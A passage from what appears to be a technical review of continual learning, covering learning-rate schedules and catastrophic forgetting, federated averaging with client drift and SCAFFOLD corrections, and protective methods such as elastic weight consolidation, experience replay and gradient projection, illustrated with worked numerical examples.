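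They compared it with plain SGD on three sequences of 20 tasks, with one pass through each task's images. The plain network used a learning rate of 0.01 throughout. The stable network started at 0.1 and multiplied the rate by 0.8 after each task. Accuracies below are in per cent. The last column shows the network's best accuracy on each task, averaged across tasks, calculated by adding the average loss in accuracy to the final average.

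| Tasks | Recipe | Final average | Average forgetting | Average best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | Plain | 46.3 | 52 | 96 |
| Rotated digits | Stable | 70.8 | 10 | 80 |
| Digits with shuffled pixels | Plain | 44.4 | 53 | 95 |
| Digits with shuffled pixels | Stable | 80.1 | 9 | 89 |
| Small photographs, five classes per task | Plain | 40.4 | 31 | 70 |
| Small photographs, five classes per task | Stable | 59.9 | 8 | 68 |

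The final averages improved greatly, and on all three sequences they also beat those of three more complicated methods for preventing forgetting. But the last column shows that the stable networks learned less in the first place. On rotated digits, their best scores were about 15 points lower. The falling learning rate probably contributed, since it was below the plain network's 0.01 from the 12th task onwards and was about 0.0014 for the 20th. Dropout may also have lowered the scores. The comparison changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the learning rate contributed to either the higher final averages or the lower best scores.

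A smaller experiment with two tasks helps separate the effects of training before a switch from those of training after it. Networks learned each task with either the stable recipe or a "plastic" one, which had no dropout, no decay and larger batches. Forgetting of the first task was 1.6 when both tasks used the stable recipe and 19.4 when both used the plastic one. It was 4.8 when only the first task used the stable recipe and 12.5 when only the second did. How the network learned the first task therefore affected forgetting more than how it learned the second.

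The same experiment shows that the theory's upper limit on forgetting is a poor guide to which of two networks will forget more. The network with a stable first task and a plastic second one had a largest curvature of 2.2, and its weights moved a distance of 174. With the order reversed, the largest curvature was 7.7 and the distance 75. The formula's upper limit is higher for the first network, but that network forgot much less. An upper limit can be loose and still be correct, and Mirzadeh and colleagues expect this one to be loose in networks with many weights, where the movement rarely follows the steepest direction.

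The stable recipe also improved other methods. A network that replayed a small store of old examples ended training on the rotated digits with 69.2% accuracy, and adding the recipe raised that to 78.2%. A well-chosen learning rate and replay therefore seem to help in partly different ways.

### Schedules without a planned end

Re-warming raises the learning rate just as training moves to data unlike any the network has seen, so it risks large changes to the weights that support performance on earlier groups. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) compared a repeated cosine schedule with an infinite one, first on images and then on text.

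The larger image experiment trained a network on 1.28 million photographs of objects, then a million photographs of places, then 91,000 satellite images used to judge fire risk. The network learned without labels, by filling in hidden parts of each picture. To test it, the experimenters froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its output for each dataset.

| | Objects | Places | Fire risk |
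|---|---|---|---|
| After objects only, cosine | 60.3 | 30.6 | 60.1 |
| After objects only, infinite | 59.7 | 30.6 | 60.4 |
| After all three, cosine | 33.4 | 23.4 | 62.3 |
| After all three, infinite | 36.4 | 25.2 | 62.1 |
| After all three with replay, cosine | 54.4 | 31.1 | 61.1 |
| After all three with replay, infinite | 57.5 | 31.5 | 61.5 |

The infinite schedule preserved about three more points on the oldest dataset and made almost no difference on the newest. Replay had a much larger effect. Mixing a stored 5% of each earlier dataset into training raised the objects score by 21 points under either schedule. Forward transfer was nearly the same for both schedules, so the results give no reason to expect an infinite schedule to help with a group the agent has never met. The test also trains a new classifier for each dataset, which makes it less demanding than a zero-shot test of the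 network's answers.

For text, the experimenters trained a language model with 570 million weights on 100 billion tokens of English web pages and then 100 billion tokens of computer code. The cosine schedule raised the learning rate back to a peak of 0.0003 when the code arrived, while the infinite schedules kept it constant at 0.0001 or 0.0002. On a set of mostly English reasoning and language tests, the models then averaged 38.6% with the cosine schedule, 40.1% with the lower constant rate and 39.3% with the higher one. When half of the second-stage training data came from the original web pages, the averages rose to between 46.4% and 46.8% under every schedule.

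The lower constant rate preserved more English but fitted the code slightly worse, as we would expect from the one-number model. However, less total learning probably does not fully explain the reduced forgetting. A cosine curve from 0.0003 down to 0.00003 averages about 0.000165, which is below the higher constant rate, yet the model trained at that constant rate forgot less than the one trained on the cosine curve, so avoiding the return to the peak rate seems to help in itself.

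After training on a further 100 billion tokens of German, all three models scored 28.1% on German tests. The infinite schedule's lead was a hundredth of a point, too small to support the claim in *Beyond Cosine Decay* that it adapts better. The paper's more cautious advice, that developers have to tune the constant rate for each case, is sounder. With replay, the lower rate was still better for images, while the higher one was better for text.

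Being able to continue training without a planned end is useful even where it improves accuracy only slightly, since nobody knows how many professions will adopt the office assistant. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) calls training without a fixed end a necessary stepping stone to continual learning. In practice, developers combine several of these ideas. *Thomson* (2026), an account of the continued training of large language models, describes a warmup, then a rate proportional to 1/√t, which does not depend on the total amount of data, and finally a linear fall to the minimum over the last 20% of training. The developers ran short trials and chose the peak rate that gave the lowest stable training loss. Such trials measure how well the model fits the new data, but the model lost some of its ability to handle long texts and needed later training to recover it.

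### New data and a falling rate

The best learning rate schedule also depends on when the new data arrives. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 training runs that test this. In the main experiments, a language model with 630 million weights first trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens. A fixed share of the second set was mathematics, and the experimenters varied only how the mathematics was spread over that stage.

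When the learning rate fell throughout the second stage, the model ended with a lower loss on mathematics if the experimenters introduced the subject early and mixed it with web text. When the rate was constant, the loss on mathematics was lowest if they saved all the mathematics for the end. Mixing kept the loss on web text lower in both cases, so the experimenters had to trade performance on one against the other only when the rate was constant.

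The one-number model helps explain this reversal. At a constant rate η, an observation k steps before the end has weight η(1 − η)ᵏ, so the latest observations count most. Under a 1/t rate, all observations count equally, and if the rate falls to zero faster than 1/t, the last ones count least. Mathematics that arrives when the rate is almost zero therefore has little effect. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* reaches a similar result with a model that has many weights and also learns from noisy data.

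In all 19 comparisons of when to begin lowering the learning rate, it was best to start well after the new data had arrived. The decay worked best when it covered only the last 10% to 40% of the training on mathematics. To serve the electricians well, the agent should therefore train on their data at a high rate for a while, then lower the rate over a short final stretch. The experimenters chose these timings to minimize the loss on the new material, so an agent that must also keep serving the nurses well might need different ones.

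### Smaller steps when the loss is high

All the schedules so far depend on the number of steps. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, make the rate depend on the loss instead. They study *fine-tuning*, the further training of a trained model on a narrower dataset, and assume the developers have none of the old data.

Their argument starts from a limit on how much one update can raise the loss on old material:

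rise in old loss ≤ C₁η√L + C₂η²L

The distance an update moves the weights limits how much it can change the probability of an old answer. That distance is the learning rate times the length of the gradient. Prashant and colleagues show that the gradient's length is at most a constant times √L, where L is the loss on the current batch and the constant depends on the network. A badly predicted batch can therefore move the weights a long way and greatly weaken old abilities.

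To keep the first term constant, they set

η = κ/√L

where κ controls how much change each step may cause. The limit on total forgetting is then proportional to κ times the number of steps. In practice, they replace L with a running average that gives the newest batch a weight of 0.1, and they cap the rate at 0.00005. They call the method FINCH.

In one experiment, two language models learned facts about 200 invented authors. The models then answered multiple-choice questions about the authors and took four general tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. The table shows accuracy on the new facts, in per cent, and the average change on the general tests, in points.

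| | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, general tests | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Standard cosine schedule | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Same schedule, small rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| Gradients limited to length 0.001 | 71.8 | −7.1 | 78.0 | −3.6 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

A uniformly small rate prevented most of the forgetting but also most of the learning. Limiting the length of the gradient was a poor compromise between learning and forgetting. FINCH allowed the models to learn as much as the standard schedule did while keeping nearly all of their general ability, so the improvement came from the timing of the large steps. The pattern held when the new material was chemistry or the Galician language. Across both models and all three kinds of material, the average changes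 on the general tests added up to −61.9 points for standard training and −3.9 for FINCH, although in these sums gains on some tests cancel losses on others.

When groups arrive one after another, the rule is awkward because it gives the smallest steps to a new group's requests. The agent predicts these requests worst, so they produce a high loss. If the loss jumps from 0.25 to 4 when the electricians arrive, the formula cuts the learning rate to a quarter of its previous value.

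In the one-number model, with a loss of half the squared distance, the rule cancels the distance from the update, so θ moves by the same fixed amount towards every observation. A very surprising user changes the estimate no more than a mildly surprising one. This limits the damage from a wrong label or a hostile user, but it also removes the long early steps that let the fast learner overtake the slow one after three observations. If the harbour clerks stay for only twenty corrected answers, the assistant may learn little from them. Prashant and colleagues trained for up to five passes through each dataset, which left time to catch up.

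The running average weakens the protection at the switch. In the example, the first batch from the electricians raises the average loss from 0.25 to only 0.625, so the rate falls by 37% instead of 75%, and the full reduction takes about twenty batches. Faster averaging would protect the nurses sooner but make the rate more erratic.

A high loss can also mean that a group's requests are hard to predict, even when they are familiar. The agent would then take small steps for as long as that group stayed. This is sensible if the group's data are noisy, but it slows learning if the group's work is just complicated.

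Each experiment switched datasets only once, from the original training to one new dataset, and the models had at most 8 billion weights. The theory applies to SGD, but the experiments used AdamW, which, like Adam, adjusts the step for each weight separately. This difference can matter when partners change, as the Hanabi experiment in a later section shows. The upper bound on forgetting also grows with the number of steps, so it doesn't guarantee that a model will retain what it learned from the first group after training on dozens of others.

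### Preparing the network before the next group arrives

Mirzadeh and colleagues' two-task experiment suggested that training on the old task matters more than training on the new one. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this in language models with more than 80 *pretraining* (initial training) runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. They wanted pretraining to end in a wide valley, where later changes to the weights would do less harm.

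One of their tools is *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low even after a small change in the worst direction:

minimise over θ the maximum of L(θ + ε), for all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Each step first moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to update the original weights. This requires two gradient calculations per step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

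A high learning rate can have a similar effect without extra computation. In a valley with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, that factor is below −1, so the network overshoots further with every step and cannot settle there. At a rate of 0.1, only valleys with a curvature below 20 are stable, while at 0.01 the limit is 200. Lowering the rate at the end of training lets the network settle into narrower valleys, which suggests that long annealing could make it more fragile.

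The experiments supported this reasoning. Watts and colleagues trained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned them on computer code. They compared models that had learned the code equally well. Fine-tuning raised the loss on web text by 0.5 after standard pretraining but by 0.1 after pretraining with SAM, an 80% reduction in forgetting. Higher peak learning rates also reduced forgetting, even when they made the pretrained model worse. Annealing over the last 20% of pretraining gave the best pretrained model, but annealing over the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best balance between learning code and retaining web text.

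A developer who chooses the model with the best scores before fine-tuning may therefore choose the one that forgets more afterwards. Watts and colleagues found the same with a billion-weight model that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on another 50 billion, either in the standard way or with SAM. The SAM version scored slightly lower before later training, 42.9 against 43.2. After that training, it had forgotten less than the standard version: 31% less with one mathematics dataset, 22% less with another and 35% less with general instructions. SAM showed no advantage with a collection of texts about music, and Watts and colleagues do not know why.

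They also checked whether curvature explains the benefit. The quadratic formula usually overestimated the damage, and it became less accurate with more pretraining and larger fine-tuning steps. But SAM and higher learning rates lowered the curvature along the direction that fine-tuning moved the weights, so the proposed mechanism fits the data at least roughly.

For a single switch between groups, these results favour a high learning rate before the switch and small steps after it. In a longer sequence, the two recommendations conflict. If an assistant learns from nurses, then lawyers, then electricians, its training on the lawyers comes after one switch and before another, so it calls for both small steps and a high rate. Multiplying the rate by 0.8 after each task, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did, favours the earliest groups. A constant rate treats successive groups more equally but lets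 the assistant forget the older ones. Keeping an unannealed copy of the assistant for further training, and annealing only the copy that users receive, avoids part of the conflict. Each group then gets a well-settled assistant, and the next round of training doesn't have to start from the narrow valley in the loss that annealing leads to.

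## Learning from many groups at once and averaging the results

If all the professions used the office assistant in the same weeks, the company could shuffle their requests together, but a hospital may refuse to share its records. *Federated learning* avoids that problem by having each participant, or *client*, train a copy of the model on its own data and send back only the changed weights. A client can be a phone, a hospital or a company. In the examples below, each client stands for one group.

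### Federated averaging, step by step

The standard method is *federated averaging* (FedAvg), which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It repeats a round of three steps:

1. The server sends the current model to the clients.
2. Each client's copy takes K steps of SGD on that client's own data, at a local learning rate η.
3. The clients return their copies and the server averages the weights, usually counting clients with more data more heavily. The average becomes the next model.

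If K is 1 and every client takes part with all its data, a round equals one step of ordinary gradient descent on all the clients' combined data. But sending models back and forth is slow, so developers let each copy take many steps before the server averages them.

When the clients are phones, only a small share ever takes part. Charles and Konečný (2020), in *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods*, describe a keyboard model that learned to predict the next word over 3,000 rounds, with up to 500 phones in each. At most 1.5 million phones took part, while the app had over a billion installs. Phones typically join when they are charging and on unmetered wifi, so a group whose phones seldom meet those conditions has less influence on the model. Hospitals and banks are fewer and more reliable, and often all of them take part in every round.

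### How the copies drift apart

During its K local steps, each copy moves towards the weights that suit its own group best. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, call this *client drift* and prove that it can slow FedAvg even when every client takes part and uses all its data, so small samples are not its only cause.

An example with a single weight, x, shows how drift changes the result. It is only an illustration, with no noise and far simpler losses than a real network has. Group A has the loss ½(x − 1)² and group B has the loss 2(x + 1)². Each group has an optimum c, which is 1 for A and −1 for B, and a curvature h, which is 1 for A and 4 for B. Moving x a given distance from a group's optimum therefore costs B four times as much as it costs A. The average loss is lowest where the two slopes cancel:

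(x − 1) + 4(x + 1) = 0, which gives x = −0.6

Each local step multiplies a copy's distance from its own optimum by 1 − ηh. After K steps, the copy has covered a share w of the distance:

w = 1 − (1 − ηh)^K

The averaged model stops moving when the two copies' movements cancel, which happens at

x = Σwc / Σw

Suppose K = 10, η = 0.1, and the server starts at x = 0. A's copy moves to 0.65 and B's to −0.99, so the average is −0.17. The average moves to −0.20 in the next round and settles at −0.21, far from the best shared value.

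This happens because B's copy almost reaches its optimum and then has nowhere further to go. It covers 99% of the distance, while A's covers 65%, so B pulls only 1.5 times as hard as A instead of four times. Smaller steps preserve more of the difference in curvature, but they take longer:

| Local rate η | Settles at | Distance from −0.6 | Rounds needed to get within 0.01 of where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
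| 0.1 | −0.208 | 0.392 | 2 |
| 0.01 | −0.556 | 0.044 | 17 |
| 0.001 | −0.596 | 0.004 | 164 |

As η approaches zero, the model settles closer to −0.6. With K = 1, it settles exactly there. If K is very large, each copy reaches its own optimum and the average ends up at 0, halfway between the two optima.

Drift also changes which group has the higher loss. Moving from −0.6 to −0.21 lowers A's loss from 1.28 to 0.73 but raises B's from 0.32 to 1.25, so the average loss rises from 0.80 to 0.99.

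The process resembles overfitting each group in turn. The share 1 − w is the weight left on a copy's starting point, like the weight (1 − η)^50 left on earlier professions in the previous section's one-number model. After ten steps at η = 0.1, the starting shared model has only 0.6% of the weight in B's copy. A single model that alternated between ten steps on A and ten on B would swing between 0.31 and −0.99. Averaging stops the swings, but the average of two copies that each fit one group too closely isn't the model that serves both groups best.

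Drift does not always move the final result. If A and B had the same curvature, their w values would be equal and the model would settle at the right point however far the copies drifted. It would also settle there if A and B shared an optimum.

### Why the local learning rate has to fall

Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*, proved that a decaying learning rate removes this error under certain conditions. Every client's loss must be bowl-shaped, with a curvature of at least μ and at most L everywhere. The noise and size of the gradients must stay within fixed limits throughout training, and every client must take part in every round. The learning rate at local step t must be

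η_t = 2 / (μ(γ + t))

where γ is the larger of 8L/μ and K. The expected gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible average loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the total number of steps each client takes. Li and colleagues proved similar results for two ways of choosing a random subset of clients each round. Neural networks do not have bowl-shaped losses, so the theorem does not cover them.

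They also showed that a fixed rate can fail even under favourable conditions. They constructed a regression problem with bowl-shaped losses in which every client uses all its data. With more than one local step and a small fixed rate, FedAvg settles at a distance from the optimum that is at least proportional to (K − 1)η. In the two-group example, this distance is about 0.48(K − 1)η when η is small. A fixed rate can still reach the optimum on some problems, such as the two-group example when the groups have equal curvatures.

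Li and colleagues' theory predicts that, as the number of local steps K increases, the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy first falls and then rises. They saw this pattern on datasets where some clients had much more data than others, but not on a set of handwritten digits that they had divided equally among 100 clients.

Many systems have a second learning rate, which the server uses when it updates the shared model:

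x ← x + s(average of the copies − x)

Setting s to 1 gives plain averaging. In the two-group example, the model stops when the average of the copies equals x, whatever the value of s, so lowering s only makes the model approach −0.21 more slowly. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (Reddi, Charles and colleagues, 2020) points out that developers must lower the local rate, not the server's, because the drift from a constant local rate never disappears. Lowering the server's rate reduces the noise from random choices of clients and examples, but on its own it only brings the model more precisely to the wrong point.

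### Trading accuracy for speed

A low local learning rate from the start would avoid most of the drift, but a high one often makes faster progress. Charles and Konečný explain why for quadratic losses like those in the example. They show that FedAvg behaves like SGD on a different loss, which they call the *surrogate loss*. The surrogate is often easier to minimise than the true loss, which is the one developers want to minimise.

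It is easier because its curvature is more even. In a network with many weights, gradient descent is slow when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, since a step small enough for the steepest direction makes little progress in the flattest. Suppose the groups' curvatures range from 1 to 4, so that the steepest direction can be up to four times as steep as the flattest. After ten local steps, the surrogate's corresponding limit is

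(1 − (1 − 4η)^10) / (1 − (1 − η)^10)

This is 3.5 when η is 0.01 and 1.5 when η is 0.1. The flattening that speeds up training also weakens B's pull in the two-group example.

A larger server rate can partly make up for small local steps. In the example, a server with s = 4.6 would reach −0.56 in one round at η = 0.01. This works because there is only one weight. With many weights, no single server rate is ideal for every direction.

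Charles and Konečný tested their account on image and text tasks with ten local steps per round. On a set of small photographs spread over 500 clients, with the server's learning rate fixed, a local learning rate of 0.01 was ahead at first, but 0.001 later overtook it. The differences were much smaller for handwriting and Shakespeare's text. They then tuned the server's rate separately for each local rate. On all three tasks, a local rate of zero, which eliminates drift, caught up with higher rates only near the end of training. They conclude that drift may matter little in practice if developers can run only a limited number of rounds.

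They suggest starting with a high local rate and lowering both rates when the loss stops improving. They took all their measurements on clients from the training population, so the results do not show how the choice of rates affects people who join later. A later section discusses this question.

### Correcting the drift

A client can correct the direction of its steps instead of making them smaller. FedProx, a simple remedy, adds a penalty for moving away from the server's model. This keeps the clients' copies close to that model but also limits how much they learn. SCAFFOLD, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, estimates how each client's gradient differs from the average and subtracts the difference.

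Each client i stores an estimate bᵢ of its own gradient, and the server stores the average of these estimates, b. They all start at zero. Each round then works as follows:

1. The server sends x and b to the clients, and each client sets its copy y equal to x.
2. Each client takes K corrected steps: y ← y − η(gᵢ(y) − bᵢ + b), where gᵢ(y) is the gradient on its own data.
3. Each client updates its estimate: bᵢ ← bᵢ − b + (x − y)/(Kη).
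4. The server averages the copies to get the new x and updates b with the changes in the clients' estimates.

The update in step 3 needs no extra gradient calculations. The total distance moved, divided by Kη, is the average corrected gradient. Adding bᵢ − b removes the correction and leaves the average gradient of the client's own loss during that round.

In the two-group example, all the estimates start at zero, so the first round is the same as before and ends at −0.17. The clients then store b_A = −0.65 and b_B = 0.99, whose average is 0.17. With these corrections, A's copy moves toward 0.18 instead of 1 in the second round, and B's moves toward −0.79 instead of −1. The average of the copies moves to −0.37, then to −0.49, −0.55, −0.58 and −0.59 over the next four rounds. At the same local rate of 0.1, plain averaging got stuck at −0.21.

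At the best shared point, −0.6, the groups' own gradients are −1.6 and 1.6. Once the clients have learned these values, each client's correction cancels its gradient at that point, so both copies stay there. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (Mangold, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the ideal correction because it leads every client to the same optimum.

The correction can save many rounds when developers need high accuracy. According to earlier results that Mangold and colleagues summarise, FedAvg needs about ten times as many rounds to reduce its error to a tenth on bowl-shaped losses, while SCAFFOLD needs only a roughly fixed number of extra rounds. Mangold and colleagues also found that noisy gradients leave SCAFFOLD with a smaller error of its own, which does not shrink as more clients join.

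Clients must keep their estimates from one round to the next. Reddi and colleagues consider this practical for large institutions but not for phones, which may take part only once. Later versions reduce the burden on clients in other ways. For example, *An Alternating Minimization Algorithm for Federated Sparse Orthogonal Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) uses a correction that each client calculates from the model it receives and its own stored gradients, so the correction does not have to be sent separately.

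Measurements of drift partly support the method. In *Fractional Order Federated Learning for Battery Electric Vehicle Energy Consumption Modeling* (2026), copies drifted furthest under FedAvg on one set of driving data, and SCAFFOLD controlled the drift better than FedProx. But the order of the methods changed late in training on a version of the data with more detail about each trip.

### Results on uneven data

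SCAFFOLD can also do worse than plain averaging. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization in Federated Learning with Highly Heterogeneous Data*, tested both on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They divided the photographs among 100 clients so that each had a very uneven mix of categories, and only ten clients took part in each of the 1,000 rounds. FedAvg reached 45.8% accuracy and SCAFFOLD 44.3%.

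Liu and colleagues blame outdated corrections. A client that takes part in one round out of ten has an estimate of its gradient on a much older model, but SCAFFOLD gives old and new estimates the same weight in the server's average. Their method, FedMoSWA, moves the server's estimate part of the way towards the average of the newest estimates, as a running average does. It also lowers the local learning rate to a tenth of its starting value during each round, then resets it for the next. The server moves the shared model 1.5 times as far as averaging the clients' copies would.

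FedMoSWA reached 61.9% in the same test. With a less uneven mix of categories, FedMoSWA reached 67.9% and FedAvg reached 54.2%. Another comparison supports the explanation about outdated corrections. When every client took part in every round, SCAFFOLD reached 59.9%, only 2.6 points behind a version of FedMoSWA that used the new correction without the other changes.

Uneven data may hurt performance less when the network has already learned from other data. Liu and colleagues also trained a larger, pretrained image network on a different set of photographs. FedAvg scored 70.9% with the most uneven division and 72.8% with the least uneven, a gap of 1.9 points compared with 8.4 on CIFAR-100. The two tests used different networks and datasets, so they do not show how much of the difference is due to pretraining.

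A more recent medical study also found a small loss from uneven data. *FedProIn* (Kumar, Garg and Sundaresan, 2026) uses shared examples of what each category looks like, learned during training, to keep the clients' copies of the model consistent. The method scored 83.5% on one set of medical images when the clients had similar data and 81.1% when they did not. On a second set, the scores were 96.2% and 95.8%.

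These scores are averages, so they could hide poor results for a client whose patients or photographs are unusual. The CIFAR-100 test is also easier in one respect, because the correct label for a photograph of a fox is the same for every client. The clients have different mixtures of photographs, but one model could in principle serve them all.

### What averaging cannot fix

Groups can also disagree about the right answer. Li and colleagues measure the differences between groups with a quantity that they call Γ:

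Γ = lowest average loss with one shared model − average of the groups' own lowest losses

In the two-group example, the best shared model has an average loss of 0.80, and each group could have a loss of zero with its own model, so Γ is 0.80. At η = 0.1, plain averaging gives a loss of 0.99. Drift accounts for 0.19 of that, and the other 0.80 would remain even if training found the best shared value exactly.

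Drift correction does not reduce this part of the loss. *Solution-space heterogeneity shapes federated learning dynamics across partial differential equations* (2026) shows, for a related method, that the corrections add up to zero across clients and so leave the average loss function unchanged. They help the clients find the compromise that minimises this function, but do not lower its minimum.

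The best compromise may be unacceptable to every group. Suppose x represents the length of an answer, and each group accepts only values within 0.3 of its optimum. A accepts values from 0.7 to 1.3, and B from −1.3 to −0.7. The best shared value, −0.6, is outside both ranges. Choosing B's optimum, −1, would raise the average loss from 0.80 to 1.0 but satisfy one group instead of none. In the coffee ratings discussed earlier, using one rule for everybody similarly lowered satisfaction in several groups.

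A neural network is more flexible than a single number because its answer can depend on clues in the request about who is asking. With such clues, the groups' data could differ greatly while Γ stayed close to zero. The groups still conflict when they make identical requests but need different answers.

*Joint Domain-Class Modeling for Federated Learning Under Feature Skew* (2026) describes a way to build group differences into a shared image classifier. Clients first train briefly, and the server groups them by the directions their weights moved. The classifier then gets a separate output for every combination of group and category, so three groups and ten categories would need 30 outputs instead of ten. Personalised models instead let each group keep some weights of its own.

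## Methods that protect earlier learning, and what they cost

Federated averaging works only while all the groups take part. When groups arrive one after another, developers need another way to preserve what the agent learned from earlier groups. They can penalise changes to important weights, keep some old examples, remove the part of each update that would damage earlier learning, or train the agent on its own answers, which tends to change it less.

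### Elastic weight consolidation

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes a weight harder to change the more it mattered to an earlier group. Suppose training on group A ends at the weights θ*. The developers estimate an importance Fᵢ for each weight, and training on group B then minimises

L_B(θ) + ½λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_B is the loss on B and λ sets the strength of the protection. Each SGD step becomes

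θᵢ ← θᵢ − η[∂L_B/∂θᵢ + λFᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)]

The added term pulls each weight back towards its old value, like a spring that is stiffer for more important weights. The importance comes from a statistical quantity called the *Fisher information*:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x, θ*) / ∂θᵢ)²

Here x ranges over A's inputs, and y over answers drawn from the network's own probabilities. Fᵢ is large if a small change to weight i would noticeably change those probabilities. The developers must store θ* and F, two extra numbers for every weight, but they can delete A's data. That would suit a hospital whose records have to stay on its own computers.

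The two groups from the previous section show what the penalty can achieve. Group A has its optimum at 1 and a curvature of 1, and group B has its optimum at −1 and a curvature of 4. Suppose the agent learns A first and stops at 1, and the importance equals A's curvature. Training on B then ends at x = (λ − 4)/(λ + 4):

| λ | Ends at | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
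| 1 | −0.60 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 4.08 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 7.40 |

With λ = 1, EWC finds the best shared value, −0.6, without using any of A's data. But this is the same compromise that both groups might reject, and changing λ only moves the loss from one group to the other.

In a real network, the penalty is less accurate because it treats each weight separately and describes the effect of changes only near θ*. Suppose a single weight θ gives the probability of answering "yes" as p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Its importance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but 0.01 when p is 0.99. If later training moves p from 0.99 to 0.5, the penalty (with λ = 1) is 0.10, while the actual change in the output, in a measure explained below, is 0.64. EWC can therefore give weak protection to the answers an agent was most sure of.

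The penalties also accumulate. If every group has the same curvature and λ is 1, the second group moves the estimate halfway to its own optimum, the third a third of the way, and the twentieth a twentieth. The agent behaves like the 1/t learner from the one-number model. An online version of EWC avoids this build-up by multiplying the old importances by a factor γ below 1 after each group. With γ = 0.9, each new group eventually moves the estimate a tenth of the way.

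That fading depends only on age, so a rule for hospital discharges that still applies loses its protection as quickly as one the hospital has dropped. Meinert and colleagues argue that leaving part of a network free for new learning is not enough over a long life if the agent keeps adding protection and never learns when to relax an obsolete constraint.

EWC also requires someone to decide when training on a group has finished, so that they can record θ* and F. If nurses and electricians use the assistant in alternate hours, there is no obvious time to do this.

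### Experience replay

*Experience replay* stores examples from earlier groups and mixes them into training on the current one. If a share r of each batch comes from storage, the agent minimises

(1 − r) × loss on the current group + r × loss on the stored examples

This is a partial version of the shuffling that worked well on the rotated digits. It protects performance on the stored examples and on requests that resemble them, so the choice of examples determines which earlier learning is protected.

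One way to protect earlier learning is to store up to a fixed number of examples from each group. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) describes a language model that translates operators' requests into computer network settings. Its developers store at most m examples from each earlier stage of training, so the memory holds up to m(k − 1) examples at stage k. With m = 100, an assistant that learns from one profession per stage would have up to 1,900 stored examples when it starts on its twentieth. A memory fixed at 1,000 examples would not grow, but it would hold only about 53 from each of the 19 earlier professions.

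A replay memory that replaces its oldest examples with new ones eventually stops protecting earlier learning. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned four parking tasks in turn, with 500,000 training steps for each. Two of the three algorithms, PPO and Drama, forgot old tasks after a switch. The third, SAC, has a replay memory of a million samples and kept its performance as long as enough samples of the old tasks remained. The memory was full after two tasks, and each new sample then replaced the oldest.

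Developers can avoid this with *reservoir sampling*, which gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in memory. But the memory then has roughly the same proportions as the population. If 80% of requests came from nurses, about 80% of stored examples will too, and a small profession may have only a handful. Quotas for each group prevent that, but they require identifying which group each example came from.

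Choosing replay examples more carefully can reduce forgetting with little loss in new learning. In *ARISE* (2026), a detector of forged media learned to recognise successive kinds of attack. With ordinary replay, average forgetting was 16.3%. When the developers devoted more of the replay to material they had measured as vulnerable, forgetting fell to 11.7%, and the score for learning new attacks fell by only 0.28 points.

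Replay can also fail when the old data are available. *ACCRUE* (2026) compares several methods for training a robot's control model on a sequence of tasks, with four task orders and four random seeds. Before this training, the model's average success rate was 0.69.

| Method | Learning of new tasks | Final forgetting | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
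| EWC | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Replay | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ACCRUE's own method | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.92 |

EWC nearly halved the forgetting, but it held back new learning so much that the robot ended up worse than if the developers had left it alone. Replay allowed the most new learning and also led to the most forgetting. ACCRUE's own method learned new tasks as well as plain training did and forgot far less, so retention did not require the loss of new learning that EWC caused.

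Replay has further drawbacks when the data comes from groups of people. Developers have to keep users' records, which the users or their employers may forbid. Replay also doesn't resolve conflicts between groups. In the two-group example, training on equal amounts of A's and B's data again leads to −0.6.

### Gradient projection

*Averaged gradient episodic memory* (A-GEM), which Chaudhry and colleagues introduced in 2019, also stores old examples, but uses them to check each update before applying it. It is a faster version of the method that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested on the rotated digits. At each step, the developers' program computes two gradients: g on the current group's data and g_ref on a random batch from memory. If their dot product g·g_ref is zero or more, a small step along g should not raise the average loss on the stored examples, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the program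 replaces g with

g′ = g − (g·g_ref / ‖g_ref‖²) g_ref

which removes the part of the step that conflicts with the stored examples. If g is (1, 1) and g_ref is (−1, 0), for example, g′ is (0, 1). The agent still learns from the current group, but only by changing the second weight.

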